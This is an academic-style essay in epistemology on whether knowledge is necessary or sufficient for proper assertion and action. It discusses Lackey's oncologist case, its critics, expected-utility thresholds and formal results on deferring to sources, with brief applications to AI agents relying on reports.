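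Lackey does not object to isolated second-hand knowledge in general. A traveller who has asked a passer-by the way to the station can pass the directions on to her companion. Matilda's epistemic position would even allow her to mention Derek's diagnosis to her husband over dinner, although she would be breaking a confidence. For Lackey, the problem arises when the hearer has a right to expect the speaker to have more than isolated second-hand knowledge.

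### The argument step by step

The argument about assertion has four steps:

1. Matilda knows that Derek has pancreatic cancer.
2. She is not in a good enough epistemic position to assert this to him.
3. If knowing p were always enough to put someone in a good enough epistemic position to assert p, Matilda would be in one.
4. So knowing p is not always enough.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to deny either that Matilda knows or that her epistemic position is inadequate. We can turn it into an argument about action by replacing "assert this to him" with "treat this as a reason in deciding what to do" and making the same change in the other steps. The conclusion then contradicts the sufficiency claim. But if the standards for assertion and action differ, someone could accept the argument about assertion and reject the one about action.

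Lackey thinks that Matilda knows because her belief is true, she has good reason to trust Nancy, and Nancy is in fact reliable. Carter and Gordon add that reductionists and non-reductionists agree that a hearer can learn something from a speaker whom she has correctly identified as an expert, provided she has no defeater. They think that denying this concedes far too much to the sceptic, since so much of what people know comes from testimony. Unlike Norman the clairvoyant's case, Matilda's therefore doesn't depend on externalism. She can say why she trusts her source, but she has no evidence for the diagnosis apart from Nancy's word, and no explanation of it.

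Whether Matilda knows the diagnosis may depend on Nancy's expertise. In the 2011 paper, Nancy is a competent medical student. Benton points out that Lackey later made her "a very competent colleague in oncology", perhaps because some readers doubted that a specialist could learn a diagnosis from a student's word alone. That doubt is reasonable, because pancreatic cancer is hard to diagnose. If Matilda does not know, the case does not count against the claim that knowledge is enough, since her ignorance would explain why she should not have spoken. Anderson rejects Lackey's argument on this ground.

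If Nancy is a colleague rather than a student, most of this doubt goes away, but Matilda's behaviour also looks better. The patient still gets an experienced oncologist's conclusion, which is much of what he came for, even if a different oncologist delivers it. The colleague version is still the fairer test of Lackey's argument, because it is much easier to agree that Matilda knows the diagnosis in that version. Readers who find fault with her only when Nancy is a student are probably worried about whether the diagnosis is right.

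Lackey also has to show that Matilda's fault is epistemic. The fault might instead be that she misleads Derek, who will naturally assume that his oncologist has looked at his scans. Lackey replies that the fault would remain even if Matilda admitted that she had not seen the results and had no specific reasons to offer for the diagnosis. In Lackey's view, Derek would still be right to resent her flat statement. Benton finds this implausible and suspects that any remaining resentment would be moral or professional.

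Carter and Gordon accept that Matilda misleads Derek, but argue that she does so by implying that her grounds are better than they are. They conclude that her lack of grounds is enough to explain why she speaks improperly. This does not quite follow, because her grounds might have been good enough if she had been open about them. Similarly, someone who exaggerates her savings to a landlord may still have enough to pay the rent. Whether Matilda's lack of grounds is enough to explain the impropriety therefore depends largely on whether Lackey is right about the version in which she admits how weak her grounds are.

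### Quantity and quality of support

Simion (2015), in *Assertion*, contrasts Lackey's objection with one of Brown's. In Brown's example, a husband complains that his friend has known for weeks about his wife's affair and said nothing. The friend admits that he knew, but says it would have been wrong to speak before he was absolutely sure, because of the damage it would do to the marriage. The friend did not have enough support, and a second witness, a letter or a photograph would have helped him.

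Lackey thinks that Matilda's support is also of the wrong quality. If three more oncologists confirmed the diagnosis, it could become almost certain, but Matilda still could not tell Derek what the scan showed. If she looked at the scan herself, she could tell him, even though she might be hardly any more confident than Nancy's report had made her. Simion argues that the objection is about quantity after all, because readers' judgments depend on how reliable they take the source to be.

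Carter and Gordon think the distinction affects the whole debate about assertion. Philosophers have mostly argued over whether a speaker needs truth, justification or knowledge. Carter and Gordon say all sides have assumed that the question is *how much* support an assertion needs. If Lackey is right, a speaker can have plenty of support and still lack the kind the occasion calls for.

Benton objects that the meaning of "quality" is unclear. It might mean having some first-hand or non-isolated knowledge, or it might refer to the source of the knowledge, such as perception, reasoning or testimony. He asks whether someone with one sound deductive argument for p has support of higher quality but lower quantity than someone with four inductive arguments. Lackey does not need to settle this to use her cases, because it is enough for her purposes that Matilda cannot say what supports the diagnosis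 and that further reports of the same kind would not change this.

Another of Lackey's examples suggests how much weight she gives to grounds. Sebastian is a paediatrician who has done extensive research on childhood vaccines. His daughter became withdrawn soon after a vaccination, and doctors have diagnosed her with autism. In his grief he stops believing that vaccines and autism are unconnected, although he recognises that all the scientific evidence supports that view. When parents ask him, he tells them there is no connection. He doesn't believe what he says, so he doesn't know it, but Lackey thinks he speaks properly.

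Benton sees a tension between this verdict and the one about Matilda. It seems odd that one doctor may assert something he does not even believe, while another may not assert something she knows. But the verdicts are consistent if grounds matter more than knowledge when someone speaks as an expert. Sebastian has excellent grounds for what he says, though he does not know it, and Matilda has hardly any for what she knows. If Lackey is right about both of them, knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for proper assertion.

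### Duties that come with a role

Lackey attributes Matilda's fault to her role as Derek's oncologist. Lackey thinks that such roles carry epistemic duties, which here may include reviewing the test results herself, having reasons for preferring this diagnosis to others, and knowing the size and nature of the cancer. Lackey thinks the main duty is to be able to explain or justify the diagnosis, at least in part. This would also account for the dinner with Matilda's husband, since she isn't speaking to him as his oncologist. An AI agent that took on an expert's role might have a similar duty.

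A sceptic could say that this is only a rule of the medical profession and has nothing to do with whether Matilda's support is good enough. According to Carter and Gordon, Lackey answers that institutions forbid such assertions because they are epistemically bad. She imagines the medical profession changing its rules to let specialists base a diagnosis entirely on a single reliable report. She argues that the profession would no longer serve its epistemic purpose, and patients would stop going to specialists for the information only specialists can give.

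This is a good argument against specialists routinely working this way, but a weaker one against their doing so on a single occasion. If specialists usually examined the evidence themselves and only occasionally passed on a trusted colleague's conclusion, patients would have little reason to stop consulting them. Bird and Hills go further, arguing that medicine and science depend on experts passing on results in this way.

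### What kind of grounds the expert needs

Philosophers who agree with Lackey about Matilda give different accounts of what she is missing. Carter and Gordon think she lacks understanding, and they try to specify what she would have to understand. It can't be cancer as a whole. A person trained only to read tests for pancreatic cancer could properly give Derek his results, even if she knew little about the disease's causes or treatment. And if Matilda were a leading authority on cancer but knew no details of Derek's case, there would still be something wrong with what she did.

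Carter and Gordon conclude that Matilda has to understand why the diagnosis was pancreatic cancer. She should be able to complete the sentence "Derek was given a pancreatic cancer diagnosis because ..." informatively. To do this, she must know what the tests showed and why the results rule out other conditions, though she could learn it by hearing the exact details from Nancy. She doesn't need to understand why Derek has cancer. The explanation might involve a parent who died of the disease, a bacterial infection and years of obesity, and nobody expects the person who reports his results to know all that. A friend of Derek's sister might know the full explanation and still not be entitled to give him the diagnosis.

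They give a similar example about a mathematics teacher who tells a pupil that the answer is five, not four. She should be able to say more than that the answer key gives five, though she doesn't have to explain why the axioms of arithmetic are true. An answer key is an unexplained output, though it may be very reliable. The teacher can know from it that the answer is five, but her pupils expect her to know how to work it out.

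Carter and Gordon apply this standard only to some assertions. A person who sees a yellow bird can say that it is yellow without understanding anything further. Carter and Gordon therefore reject the common assumption that one epistemic rule must govern all assertions. They also think people expect more of a field's leading figures, who should be able to relate what they say to a much wider body of theory.

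Bird and Hills describe a different account, proposed by DiPaolo (2022), on which someone who speaks as an expert must have knowledge grounded in her expertise. One reason for such a rule is that non-experts usually cannot evaluate what experts tell them. If an oncologist sometimes speaks from her training and sometimes repeats what she has heard, her patients may not be able to tell which she is doing.

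The two accounts can disagree about cases. Suppose a radiologist with thirty years' experience looks at Derek's scan and sees at once that he has pancreatic cancer, but cannot say what in the image makes her so sure. Her knowledge comes from her expertise, so she seems to meet DiPaolo's standard. She would have trouble meeting Carter and Gordon's, because she can say little about why the image supports this diagnosis over another. Suppose instead that Nancy gives a hospital receptionist a full account of the findings and explains how they rule out other conditions. If the receptionist follows the explanation, he may understand why Nancy reached her diagnosis, but he has no medical expertise to ground his knowledge. DiPaolo's rule would not let him speak as an expert, though it would let him pass the message on as a receptionist.

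Lackey's main duty is closer to Carter and Gordon's standard, since both concern what the speaker can explain. But she asks only for a partial explanation or justification, so she could probably accept a radiologist who pointed to an area of the scan and said it looked malignant.

Martin Montminy, in *Knowing Is Not Enough* (2017), supports Lackey's conclusion without relying on her original example. He considers three responses to that example and finds that two expose flaws in it, while the third fails. He then offers two similar counterexamples that he thinks avoid the flaws. Bird and Hills take him to hold that Lackey is largely right but needs better cases. He argues that the speaker needs something more than knowledge, but his argument does not depend on Carter and Gordon's view that the speaker lacks understanding.

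### From asserting to acting

Much of the case against Matilda depends on her having a hearer, Derek, who expects something of her, asks her questions and feels cheated by her answers. An agent can act on p without telling anyone, so the argument against the sufficiency claim for action needs other support.

Suppose that Matilda says nothing to Derek and books him for surgery on Nancy's word. She seems to have acted badly, but there are two simple explanations, neither of which involves the quality of her support for the diagnosis. First, she may not know enough besides the diagnosis to choose surgery, since surgeons need to know how large a tumour is and whether it has spread. Ichikawa could say that the diagnosis is a reason for her but not a sufficient one. Second, an unnecessary operation could do great harm, so Brown could say that Matilda needs more support.

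A better example would have low stakes and a choice that depends on a single fact. Suppose Josie's department asks her to award a small prize for the best student essay, and she gives it to Mitchell because a trustworthy colleague has told her that his essay is the best. Assume that this is true and that she knows it. Her choice is p-dependent, and a mistake would do little harm. Yet Josie seems to have done something wrong, because she should have read the essays. Agreement from two more colleagues would not change this.

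This example follows Lackey's pattern fairly closely, but a defender of the sufficiency claim can reply that Josie knew enough to give the prize to the right person, and that her fault was failing to judge the essays as she had agreed. On this view, she would have been at fault in the same way if she had agreed to sweep the floor and left it dirty. The strength of the example therefore depends on Lackey's claim that the duties of a role can be epistemic duties.

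In a later essay, *Sexual Consent and Epistemic Agency*, Lackey applies her view to an action that involves no special expertise. She argues that someone may know that another person consents to sex and still not be epistemically permitted to act on that knowledge. For example, a mutual friend's reliable word might give someone this knowledge, but he should still hear it from the person concerned. If the fault in such cases is epistemic, agents can need better grounds even when they are not experts. But many people would say that he owes the other person respect, and that the requirement is therefore moral.

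If Lackey is right that knowing something is not always enough to act on it, you can know what you ate for breakfast and still reasonably refuse the bet. The example then no longer shows that stakes can remove knowledge, because that conclusion depends on knowledge always being enough.

Another reason for wanting agents to have their own grounds, which does not depend on a hearer's expectations, is that grounds help them respond to new information. Suppose Derek mentions that he has had repeated inflammation of the pancreas, which can produce a mass that looks like a tumour on a scan. If Matilda knows what Nancy saw, she can start to judge whether this history casts doubt on the diagnosis. If she knows only Nancy's conclusion, she can't tell whether Nancy has already taken the inflammation into account, and she will have to ask. A doctor who will treat Derek for months will face many questions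 like this. The commuter only has to choose between a train and a bus, so she has much less need to know why the train is cancelled.

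## The view that probability and stakes decide

If the commuter's colleague misreads the board but the 17:40 happens to be cancelled, the commuter's belief that it is cancelled is true but is not knowledge. The necessity claim therefore implies that she should not treat the cancellation as a reason for taking the bus. But she has good evidence, and it is hard to see what she ought to do differently.

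Critics of the necessity claim use cases like hers to argue that an agent can be in a good enough position to act on p without knowing p. Several think that whether the position is good enough depends instead on how well supported p is and how much the agent stands to gain or lose.

### Acting well without knowledge

Littlejohn (2009), in *Must We Act Only on What We Know?*, describes Audrey, a traveller who stops for lunch in a place full of counterfeit dollar bills. She doesn't know about the fakes, but the ten dollars she repays her friend Coop are genuine. Philosophers commonly say that Audrey does not know she has repaid the debt, because she could so easily have handed over a fake. Littlejohn sees nothing wrong with acting on her belief. Coop would not care, and an onlooker who knew the whole story would have no reason to advise her against it. He concludes that p is an appropriate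 reason for acting if p is true and the agent is justified in believing it.

He also varies Hawthorne and Stanley's prison guard example. A prisoner is trying to escape, but actors dressed as prisoners are also wandering about, unknown to the guard. The guard correctly believes that the man is an escaping prisoner, but he doesn't know it. His orders require him to shoot, but under the necessity claim he may not act on the only premise that could justify shooting. Littlejohn thinks this is a contradiction. A defender could reply that the orders and the norm are different kinds of requirement, and that an unlucky agent may be unable to satisfy both. Audrey's case is more convincing because it doesn't depend on such a conflict.

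The main evidence for the necessity claim was that people criticise acts by saying the agent "didn't know". Littlejohn thinks this evidence is weak. Suppose Hannah relies on her excellent memory of where a restaurant is, but it moved after a fire three days ago. Sarah could naturally complain that Hannah didn't know it was there. Now suppose the restaurant is still where Hannah remembers, but a rival has tricked all the local papers into reporting that it burnt down and moved. Littlejohn thinks Hannah doesn't know in this case either, but the same complaint would sound odd. He suggests that "know" in such complaints often means little more than "truly believe".

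Gao writes in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)* (2016) that Littlejohn has since abandoned this view and now defends a knowledge norm. The view also has the awkward consequence that if the 17:40 is running after all, the commuter acts inappropriately because her belief is false, even though her evidence is just as good.

Gerken (2011), in *Warrant and action*, drops the requirement that a belief be true and treats warranted false beliefs as evidence against the knowledge norm. On his account, the degree of warrant an agent needs depends on the practical context. High stakes can raise it, and urgency can presumably lower it. A doctor might reasonably act on a single potassium reading if her patient's heart is failing, but repeat the test if she has an hour to spare.

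Gerken thinks his account can also explain the cases that led others to say that stakes affect knowledge. Fantl and McGrath's museum visitor and shipowner have read the same placard. Gerken can say that the two have equal warrant but the shipowner needs more, rather than that only the visitor knows the ship is seaworthy. This explanation is much closer to how people ordinarily think about knowledge, and it also fits Brown's surgeon case.

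Fantl and McGrath partly agree with the critics. According to a review of their *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that a belief can keep the warrant that knowledge provides even if it is false, or true only by luck, as long as its justification stays the same.

### Justified or merely excused

Hawthorne and Stanley would say that the commuter broke the norm but has a good excuse. Stanley defended this reply in 2007 in the comments on Schwarz's blog post *Should one act only upon what one knows?* Stanley argued that the norm explains why the commuter needs an excuse, and that people are excusable only if they acted on what they thought they knew.

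In *Knowledge, Practical Reasoning and Action*, Baumann (2012) objects that a defender could say this about almost any counterexample. Hawthorne and Stanley don't explain how to distinguish an excusable violation of the norm from a case that refutes it.

*Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* sets out in detail Gerken's more specific objection to an account of excuses that draws on Keith DeRose's work on assertion. On this account, someone who breaks a norm has an excuse if she reasonably believes that she is complying with it. Suppose a small child reaches for a realistic fake apple. Nobody would criticise her, but she may be too young to have the concept of knowledge. If so, she can't believe that she knows there is an apple there, and the account gives her no excuse. Gerken argues that the only remaining reason to call her excused is to save the knowledge norm.

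Timothy Williamson's different account of excuses avoids this objection. He holds that a norm typically gives rise to weaker ones, including a norm of doing what someone disposed to comply with the original would do. If it is bad to break promises, it is also bad to act as a habitual promise-breaker would. The child can satisfy such a norm without thinking about knowledge, since a person who generally acted only on what she knew would also reach for the apple. Some philosophers still feel that "excused" is too grudging a word for someone who has done everything right. *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* replies that an excuse can be an achievement, because an agent earns it by exercising cognitive abilities.

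Williamson's account seems to answer the charge that the excuse reply is ad hoc, but it makes the dispute less important to someone who is deciding what to do. The commuter cannot tell whether her colleague read the board correctly, and a person disposed to act only on knowledge would take the bus either way. The two sides give her the same advice and disagree about how to describe her choice afterwards.

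The two sides might give different advice to someone who realises that she does not know p. But Hawthorne and Stanley let her reason from the premise that p is probable, or from whatever makes it probable, so both sides need to say how probable p has to be.

### Odds, payoffs and premises known to be false

Baumann argues that expected utility explains good practical reasoning better than knowledge does, at least in the cases that defenders of the norm discuss. He compares three people who each reason from the premise that a lottery ticket will lose. The first has a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $10,000 and sells it for a cent. The second finds a ticket with the same odds and prize, and sells it for $5,000 to a man who collects things with the number 666 on them. The third refuses to pay a cent for a one-in-10,000 chance of winning $5,000.

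None of them knows that the ticket will lose, yet only John seems to reason well. His ticket was worth a cent on average, and he got $5,000 for it. The first seller gained nothing on average, and the person who refused to buy gave up an average of 49 cents.

Hawthorne and Stanley could agree that John should sell and still object to his premise, as they do in their five-dollar example. Stanley made a similar point when he told Schwarz that decision theory is about what people should do, while the knowledge norm is about how they must be related to a proposition for it to be a good reason. This is a fair defence of the norm, but if John reasons from the odds instead, the odds and the payoffs explain why he should sell.

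A defender can say that John must at least *know* the odds. Baumann imagines that Ann and Barbara receive the same information about two different lotteries and have no reason to doubt it. The information is correct only for Ann's lottery, but he finds it implausible that only Ann reasons well. Hawthorne and Stanley prefer to use epistemic probability, which depends on what the agent knows. Baumann replies that the required knowledge then no longer concerns the outside world. That goes too far, because whether three out of five passers-by pointed left is a fact about the outside world. In *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?*, Fassio and Gao examine theories that combine the two approaches. According to these theories, being rational means doing what one takes to be best given what one knows.

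Gao argues that an agent may sometimes reason from a premise she doesn't believe. Mary has to work out quickly how much fuel a lunar module needs, and uses Newton's laws, which she knows to be false but accurate enough. It would be pedantic to object to her doing so. The case is a problem for Gerken and for Littlejohn's earlier view, as well as for Hawthorne and Stanley, since they all require the agent to believe her premises. It also shows that anyone applying a probability rule must choose the right proposition. The probability that Newton's laws are exactly true is practically zero, but Mary needs only a high probability that her answer will be close enough.

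Gao uses the same example against the sufficiency claim. If Mary knows that general relativity is true but has only twenty seconds, it would be unreasonable for her to use it. Gao accepts that this counts only against people who understand "appropriate" broadly, as Hawthorne and Stanley do, because nothing is wrong with Mary's epistemic position. In a related example, Karen knows the axioms of number theory and urgently needs to know whether some claim is a theorem. Meera, who is reliable about mathematics, has told her that it is. Gao says that Karen should rely on Meera instead of starting from the axioms, even though Meera is wrong. When time is short, an unexplained output can be a better basis for action than an agent's own grounds.

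### The action threshold

We can turn the expected-utility view into a rule for acting on a report. Suppose acting gains b if p is true and loses c if p is false, and not acting yields 0. Let P be the probability of p given the report. The expected value of acting is

P × b − (1 − P) × c

This is greater than zero exactly when P is greater than c/(b + c). If a mistake would do as much harm as success would do good, the agent should act when P is above 1/2. If a mistake would do five times as much harm, P has to be above 5/6, or about 0.83. The threshold can also be very low. In one of Schwarz's examples, Alexandre has waited hours in a café for Veronique and doubts that she will come, but he wants to see her so badly that waiting longer is worth it.

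Both b and c are measured against not acting. If a patient would suffer without treatment, sparing her that suffering is part of b.

The doctor with the potassium result can use this rule, illustrated here with invented numbers. Because her patient's kidneys are failing, she puts the probability that the potassium is dangerously high at 0.3 before the test. The analyser gives a high reading for 95% of patients whose level is high and for 5% of those whose level is not. In 1,000 patients like hers, 300 have a high level, and 285 of them get a high reading. Of the other 700, 35 get a high reading by mistake. So 285 of the 320 high readings are correct, and the probability that her patient's level is high is about 0.89.

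If wrongly treating the patient would do five times as much harm as the benefit, b, of correct treatment, 0.89 is above the threshold. Treatment is worth 0.89b − 0.11 × 5b, or about 0.34b. But she may do better by checking first. A perfect check would prevent a loss of 5b in the 11% of cases where the reading is wrong, so it is worth doing if its drawbacks, including any harm from the delay, total less than about 0.55b.

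| Loss if p is false | Threshold | Value of treating on the report alone | Most a perfect check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.50 | 0.78b | 0.11b |
| 5b | 0.83 | 0.34b | 0.55b |
| 20b | 0.95 | −1.30b | 0.89b |
| 100b | 0.99 | −10.05b | 0.89b |

When the loss is 20b or more, she should not treat the patient on the reading alone. A check is then valuable because it lets her treat the 89% of patients who need treatment. The rule therefore gives the result Brown wanted for the surgeon. Reading the notes takes almost no effort and could prevent a terrible mistake, so it is worth doing even if the surgeon is nearly certain which kidney to remove.

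An imperfect check can still be useful. With a loss of 5b, a second test as accurate as the first would be worth about 0.48b if its errors were independent of the first's. Often the errors would not be independent. If red cells burst in the sample tube, for example, a second run on the same tube would probably give the same false reading, so she would need fresh blood.

On this view, an explanation can help the doctor only by changing the probability that the reading is correct or by giving her a quick way to check it. Suppose the laboratory adds that the sample was clear, with no sign of burst cells, and that only 1% of clear samples from patients with normal potassium give a high reading. The probability then rises to about 0.98. Or the laboratory might tell her what a high level would do to the patient's heart tracing, which takes her only a minute to look at. But if the laboratory would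 have given the same explanation for a false reading, the probability stays at 0.89, even if the explanation reassures her.

This view clearly conflicts with Lackey's. If three more oncologists confirm Nancy's diagnosis, the probability may become high enough for Matilda to act, and it makes no difference that she cannot say what is on the scan. In the essay-prize example, Josie has done nothing epistemically wrong if her colleague's judgment is good enough. Anyone who thinks she is at fault has to explain the fault by something other than the chance of a mistake.

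### Relying on many reports at once

Suppose an orchestrating agent bases a plan on reports from ten sub-agents, and the plan succeeds only if all ten reports are right. If each report independently has a 0.95 probability of being right, the probability that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 0.60.

If failure would do five times as much harm as success would do good, any one of these reports would be good enough to act on by itself. Three together would be too, with a 0.86 probability that all are right, but four would not. Acting on all ten would lose about 1.4b on average. For ten reports to reach the threshold, each would have to be right about 98.2% of the time.

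This conflicts with multi-premise closure, the rule about combining known claims. Baumann notes that the knowledge norm extends easily to reasoning with many premises, each of which is acceptable if the agent knows it. Hawthorne and Stanley also give each known claim a probability of 1, so they can say that an agent who knows that all ten reports are true may act on them together.

The calculation does not refute them, because in the 40% of cases where at least one report is false, the agent doesn't know all ten. But the agent usually can't tell whether it is in such a case, so following the norm doesn't alert it to the growing risk as the list of reports gets longer. Setting the threshold for knowledge above 0.95 doesn't help, because the same problem arises with longer lists of more reliable reports. If a hundred independent reports are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of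 them are true is only about 37%.

The figure of 0.60 depends on the errors being independent. The probability that every report is right is 0.95 if all ten sub-agents make errors on exactly the same occasions, and 0.50 if no two ever make errors together. An agent that sees only the ten conclusions may have no way to tell which of these figures is closest to the truth.

### When to let a source decide

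Some sources, such as weather forecasters, give probabilities instead of flat claims. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask when an agent should prefer to base every decision on such a source's probabilities rather than its own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The agent lets the source's probabilities determine its choice, and expects to do at least as well as it would by picking any option itself.

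They prove that this holds if and only if the agent meets a condition they call *Total Trust*. For every quantity X and every number t,

E<sub>agent</sub>(X | E<sub>source</sub>(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here E<sub>source</sub>(X) is the source's estimate of X, whatever it turns out to be. The condition means that if the agent supposes that the source's estimate is at least t, the agent's own estimate of X on that supposition is also at least t. X might be tomorrow's rainfall in inches or the money a bet will pay. If X is 1 when a claim is true and 0 when it is false, the estimate of X is the claim's probability.

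The condition has to cover quantities because trusting a source about claims is not enough. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, an agent is confident of any claim, supposing that the source is confident of it, even when both take further claims for granted. Yet the source would accept a gamble that pays 29, −3 or −13 in three possible situations, whatever its exact opinions are. The agent gives these situations probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so it expects to lose 0.26 by letting the source decide whether to gamble.

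An agent totally trusts the source about a particular quantity if and only if it expects the source's estimate to be at least as accurate as its own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues show that expecting a source to do better on one popular measure, the Brier score, does not guarantee even the weaker kind of trust. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) restates the equivalence and looks for a version that covers all quantities at once.

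None of these conditions requires explanations, so an agent may hand over its decisions to a source that never gives reasons, provided the source's opinions are related to its own in the right way. But the theorem compares the source's opinions with those the agent holds *before* learning what the source thinks. Once the agent has learned this, it can sometimes do better than adopt the source's opinions. In an example from the discussion of *Local Trust*, a blog post about this work, you think there is a 50% chance of rain. A forecaster, Alice, will announce either 60% or 40%, and you are sure that it will rain if she announces 60% and stay dry if she announces 40%. You would rather bet with her probabilities than with your own 50%. But after hearing her forecast you should be certain, and if you copied her 60% you would turn down some bets you were sure to win.

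*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes a "total evidence" account of relying on AI systems, in which an agent adds an expert's opinion to its other evidence instead of simply replacing its own judgment. This account fits Alice's case well. The paper also warns that irrational scepticism towards AI could lead people to reject better judgments in favour of less reliable human ones.

The theorem also shows a drawback of flat claims. If the doctor treats a high reading as the opinion that p has probability 1, she does not totally trust the analyser, because her own probability for p given a high reading is only 0.89. Compared with treating nobody, letting the analyser decide whom to treat gains about 0.11b per patient if a mistake does 5b of harm, but loses about 0.42b per patient if a mistake does 20b of harm. An analyser that printed "0.89" or "0.02" would avoid this problem, because the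 doctor could compare the figure with the threshold her decision required.

An agent may also have reason to trust a source on only some questions. Dorst and colleagues point out that you can defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

### Not knowing the error rate

All these calculations use error rates that an agent rarely has for the particular case. The doctor may have read that the analyser gives false high readings 5% of the time, but that figure is an average over many kinds of sample. Suppose 4% of samples have burst cells and always give a high reading, while intact samples from patients with normal potassium give one only 1% of the time. The average is still about 5%. But after a high reading, the probability that her patient's potassium is high is 0.98 if the cells were intact and only 0.3 if they had burst, because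 a sample with burst cells gives a high reading whatever the patient's potassium level. About one high reading in eight comes from a sample with burst cells, and the printout doesn't show which ones do.

If the doctor has no way of finding out about the sample, 0.89 is still the right figure for her to use, given her information. But she will treat some patients whose readings are worthless, which she could avoid if she knew a little more about how the laboratory got the result.

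She may not know the average rate either, but she only needs to know which side of the threshold it is on. With a prior of 0.3 and a loss of 5b, treating on a high reading is worthwhile if the false-positive rate is below about 8%. With a loss of 20b, the rate has to be below about 2%. If the analyser has tested 40 normal samples without a false alarm, she can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 8%. She would need around 150 such samples to be as confident that it is below 2%. Higher stakes therefore require a longer record and a more accurate source, and the record has to come from cases like the present one.

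The rule may give no answer when the source has no track record. Baumann concedes that expected-utility theory does not apply when an agent has no idea of the probabilities, and he finds it unclear whether any good principle covers such cases. A cautious agent could choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but then it would almost never act on a stranger's word. The knowledge norm still applies here, and it permits the agent to act on the report if the source is in fact reliable enough for the report to give the agent knowledge. But an agent with no idea how reliable the source is will seldom be able to tell that it has this permission.

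## Whether Lackey's cases show that knowledge is not enough

Lackey's critics disagree about where her argument fails. Some deny that Matilda, the oncologist, knows Derek's diagnosis. Others deny that she does anything wrong in giving it to him on Nancy's word alone, or say that what she does wrong has nothing to do with her evidence. Most of these critics write about assertion, so we also have to ask whether each reply works when Matilda treats Derek without saying anything to him. In that case she misleads nobody, but a mistake could do far more harm.

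### Whether Matilda knows

Anderson agrees with Lackey that Matilda should not have spoken, but he thinks this is because she does not know that Derek has cancer. Cancers differ in type and stage, and some spread while others don't. In his view, an oncologist who knows that a patient has cancer knows more than the truth of a simple sentence, but Nancy's report gives Matilda little more than that. He adds that Matilda can't infer how large the tumour is or whether Derek will need surgery, so if Derek asks, she can only say that she doesn't know. Anderson concludes that she doesn't know the diagnosis even when little is at stake, as when she mentions it to her husband over dinner.

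This standard seems too high. Someone who sees flames coming out of a neighbour's roof knows that the house is on fire, though she may have no idea how the fire started or whether anyone is inside. Derek's questions are about further facts, and Matilda can know the diagnosis without knowing those. Even a radiologist who had studied the scan for an hour might be unable to answer some of his questions.

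Anderson also draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities or character of the person who has it. On John Greco's account, a person knows p only if she believes the truth because of her own intellectual ability, and so deserves credit for it. Nancy read the scans, so the credit is hers. Ernest Sosa's account gives the same result if the ability that matters is Matilda's skill as an oncologist, which she didn't use. Linda Zagzebski holds that knowledge arises from acts of intellectual virtue, and Anderson thinks Matilda shows something closer to laziness. On his view, Matilda wouldn't know even if Nancy were always right, because the credit would still be Nancy's.

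The same reasoning would rule out much of the knowledge people get from one another. Anderson accepts that isolated second-hand knowledge is sometimes unproblematic, and cites Lackey's example of a visitor to Chicago who gets directions from a stranger. The stranger, like Nancy, is almost entirely responsible for the listener's true belief. If the visitor deserves enough credit for choosing a sensible person to ask, Matilda should too for trusting Nancy, since she can judge another doctor's competence much better than a tourist can judge a passer-by.

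Anderson's last theoretical argument draws on Edward Craig's view that people use the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. On this view, we should decide whether Matilda knows by taking the position of someone who wants information from her. Anderson expects that Derek, on finding out how little she can tell him, would say that she doesn't really know he has cancer. Anderson adds that the bare diagnosis is not "actionable", because it doesn't tell Derek whether to prepare for surgery, take medicine or change his diet. But whether information is actionable depends on the choice, and the diagnosis alone is enough for Derek to postpone a six-month voyage even if it won't help him plan his meals.

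Anderson can also make a weaker claim, that it is doubtful whether Matilda knows. Even this would be a problem for Lackey's argument, because she says that Matilda *clearly* knows. Anderson finds it unrealistic that an experienced oncologist would take herself to know a diagnosis on a student's word, but allows that she might if Nancy were another competent oncologist. In Lackey's later version, Nancy is a competent oncologist, so even by Anderson's account the dispute has to be about whether Matilda is at fault.

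Masashi Kasaki replies directly to Lackey's argument about action. He too denies that the agents in her examples know. He adds that even if they did know, and it were irrational for them to act, this would not give Lackey the counterexample she needs. He also offers two other explanations of why readers object to the acts. He is right about counterexamples, since Matilda might know the diagnosis and still not know enough about other things to choose surgery.

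Anyone who defends the knowledge norm by denying that Matilda knows also has to consider the commuter. The commuter can't say why the train is cancelled or when the next one will leave, and she deserves little credit for finding out. If Matilda lacks knowledge for these reasons, the commuter probably does too. Knowledge would still be enough for acting, but people would seldom get it from an unexplained output.

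### More support or better support

Bird and Hills group Simion with Anderson as denying that Matilda knows the diagnosis, which doesn't quite fit what Simion writes. She allows that Nancy's word seems good enough for Matilda to know it, but holds that Matilda needs more support because so much is at stake for Derek.

Simion defends this explanation by varying the case. Suppose Matilda has seen a single test result herself. Her knowledge is now partly first-hand, but it would still be rash to tell Derek that he has cancer. Or suppose Nancy has just enough time to add that the ultrasound shows a grey shadow on the pancreas. Matilda's knowledge is no longer isolated, but this hardly helps. Now suppose she hears the bare diagnosis from the chief physician of the oncology ward. Simion thinks Matilda could then properly pass it on, and concludes that what matters is how reliable the source is.

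Lackey can accept the first two verdicts. She thinks Matilda should be able to explain the diagnosis at least in part, and one test result or a grey shadow explains very little. The chief physician case is harder for her, because Matilda can't answer any more of Derek's questions than before. Readers who think Matilda may now speak have good reason to prefer Simion's explanation to Lackey's.

Simion also denies that the demand for extra support is epistemic, and attributes it to a moral or prudential norm that protects Derek. She explains Josie's letter of recommendation differently. Calling a student's writing polished normally implies having read some of it and liked it, which Josie hasn't done. But Josie could properly report, on a colleague's word alone, that Mitchell represents students on a faculty committee.

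This reply carries over to action more easily than most, because it depends on the harm that a mistake would do. It also implies that Matilda needs less support when little is at stake, and this seems right. Suppose that, on Nancy's word, she reserves a bed for Derek on the cancer ward and can cancel the booking at any time. Hardly anyone would object that she should have looked at the scans first. Many would object if she booked him for surgery, even though her grounds for the diagnosis would be the same.

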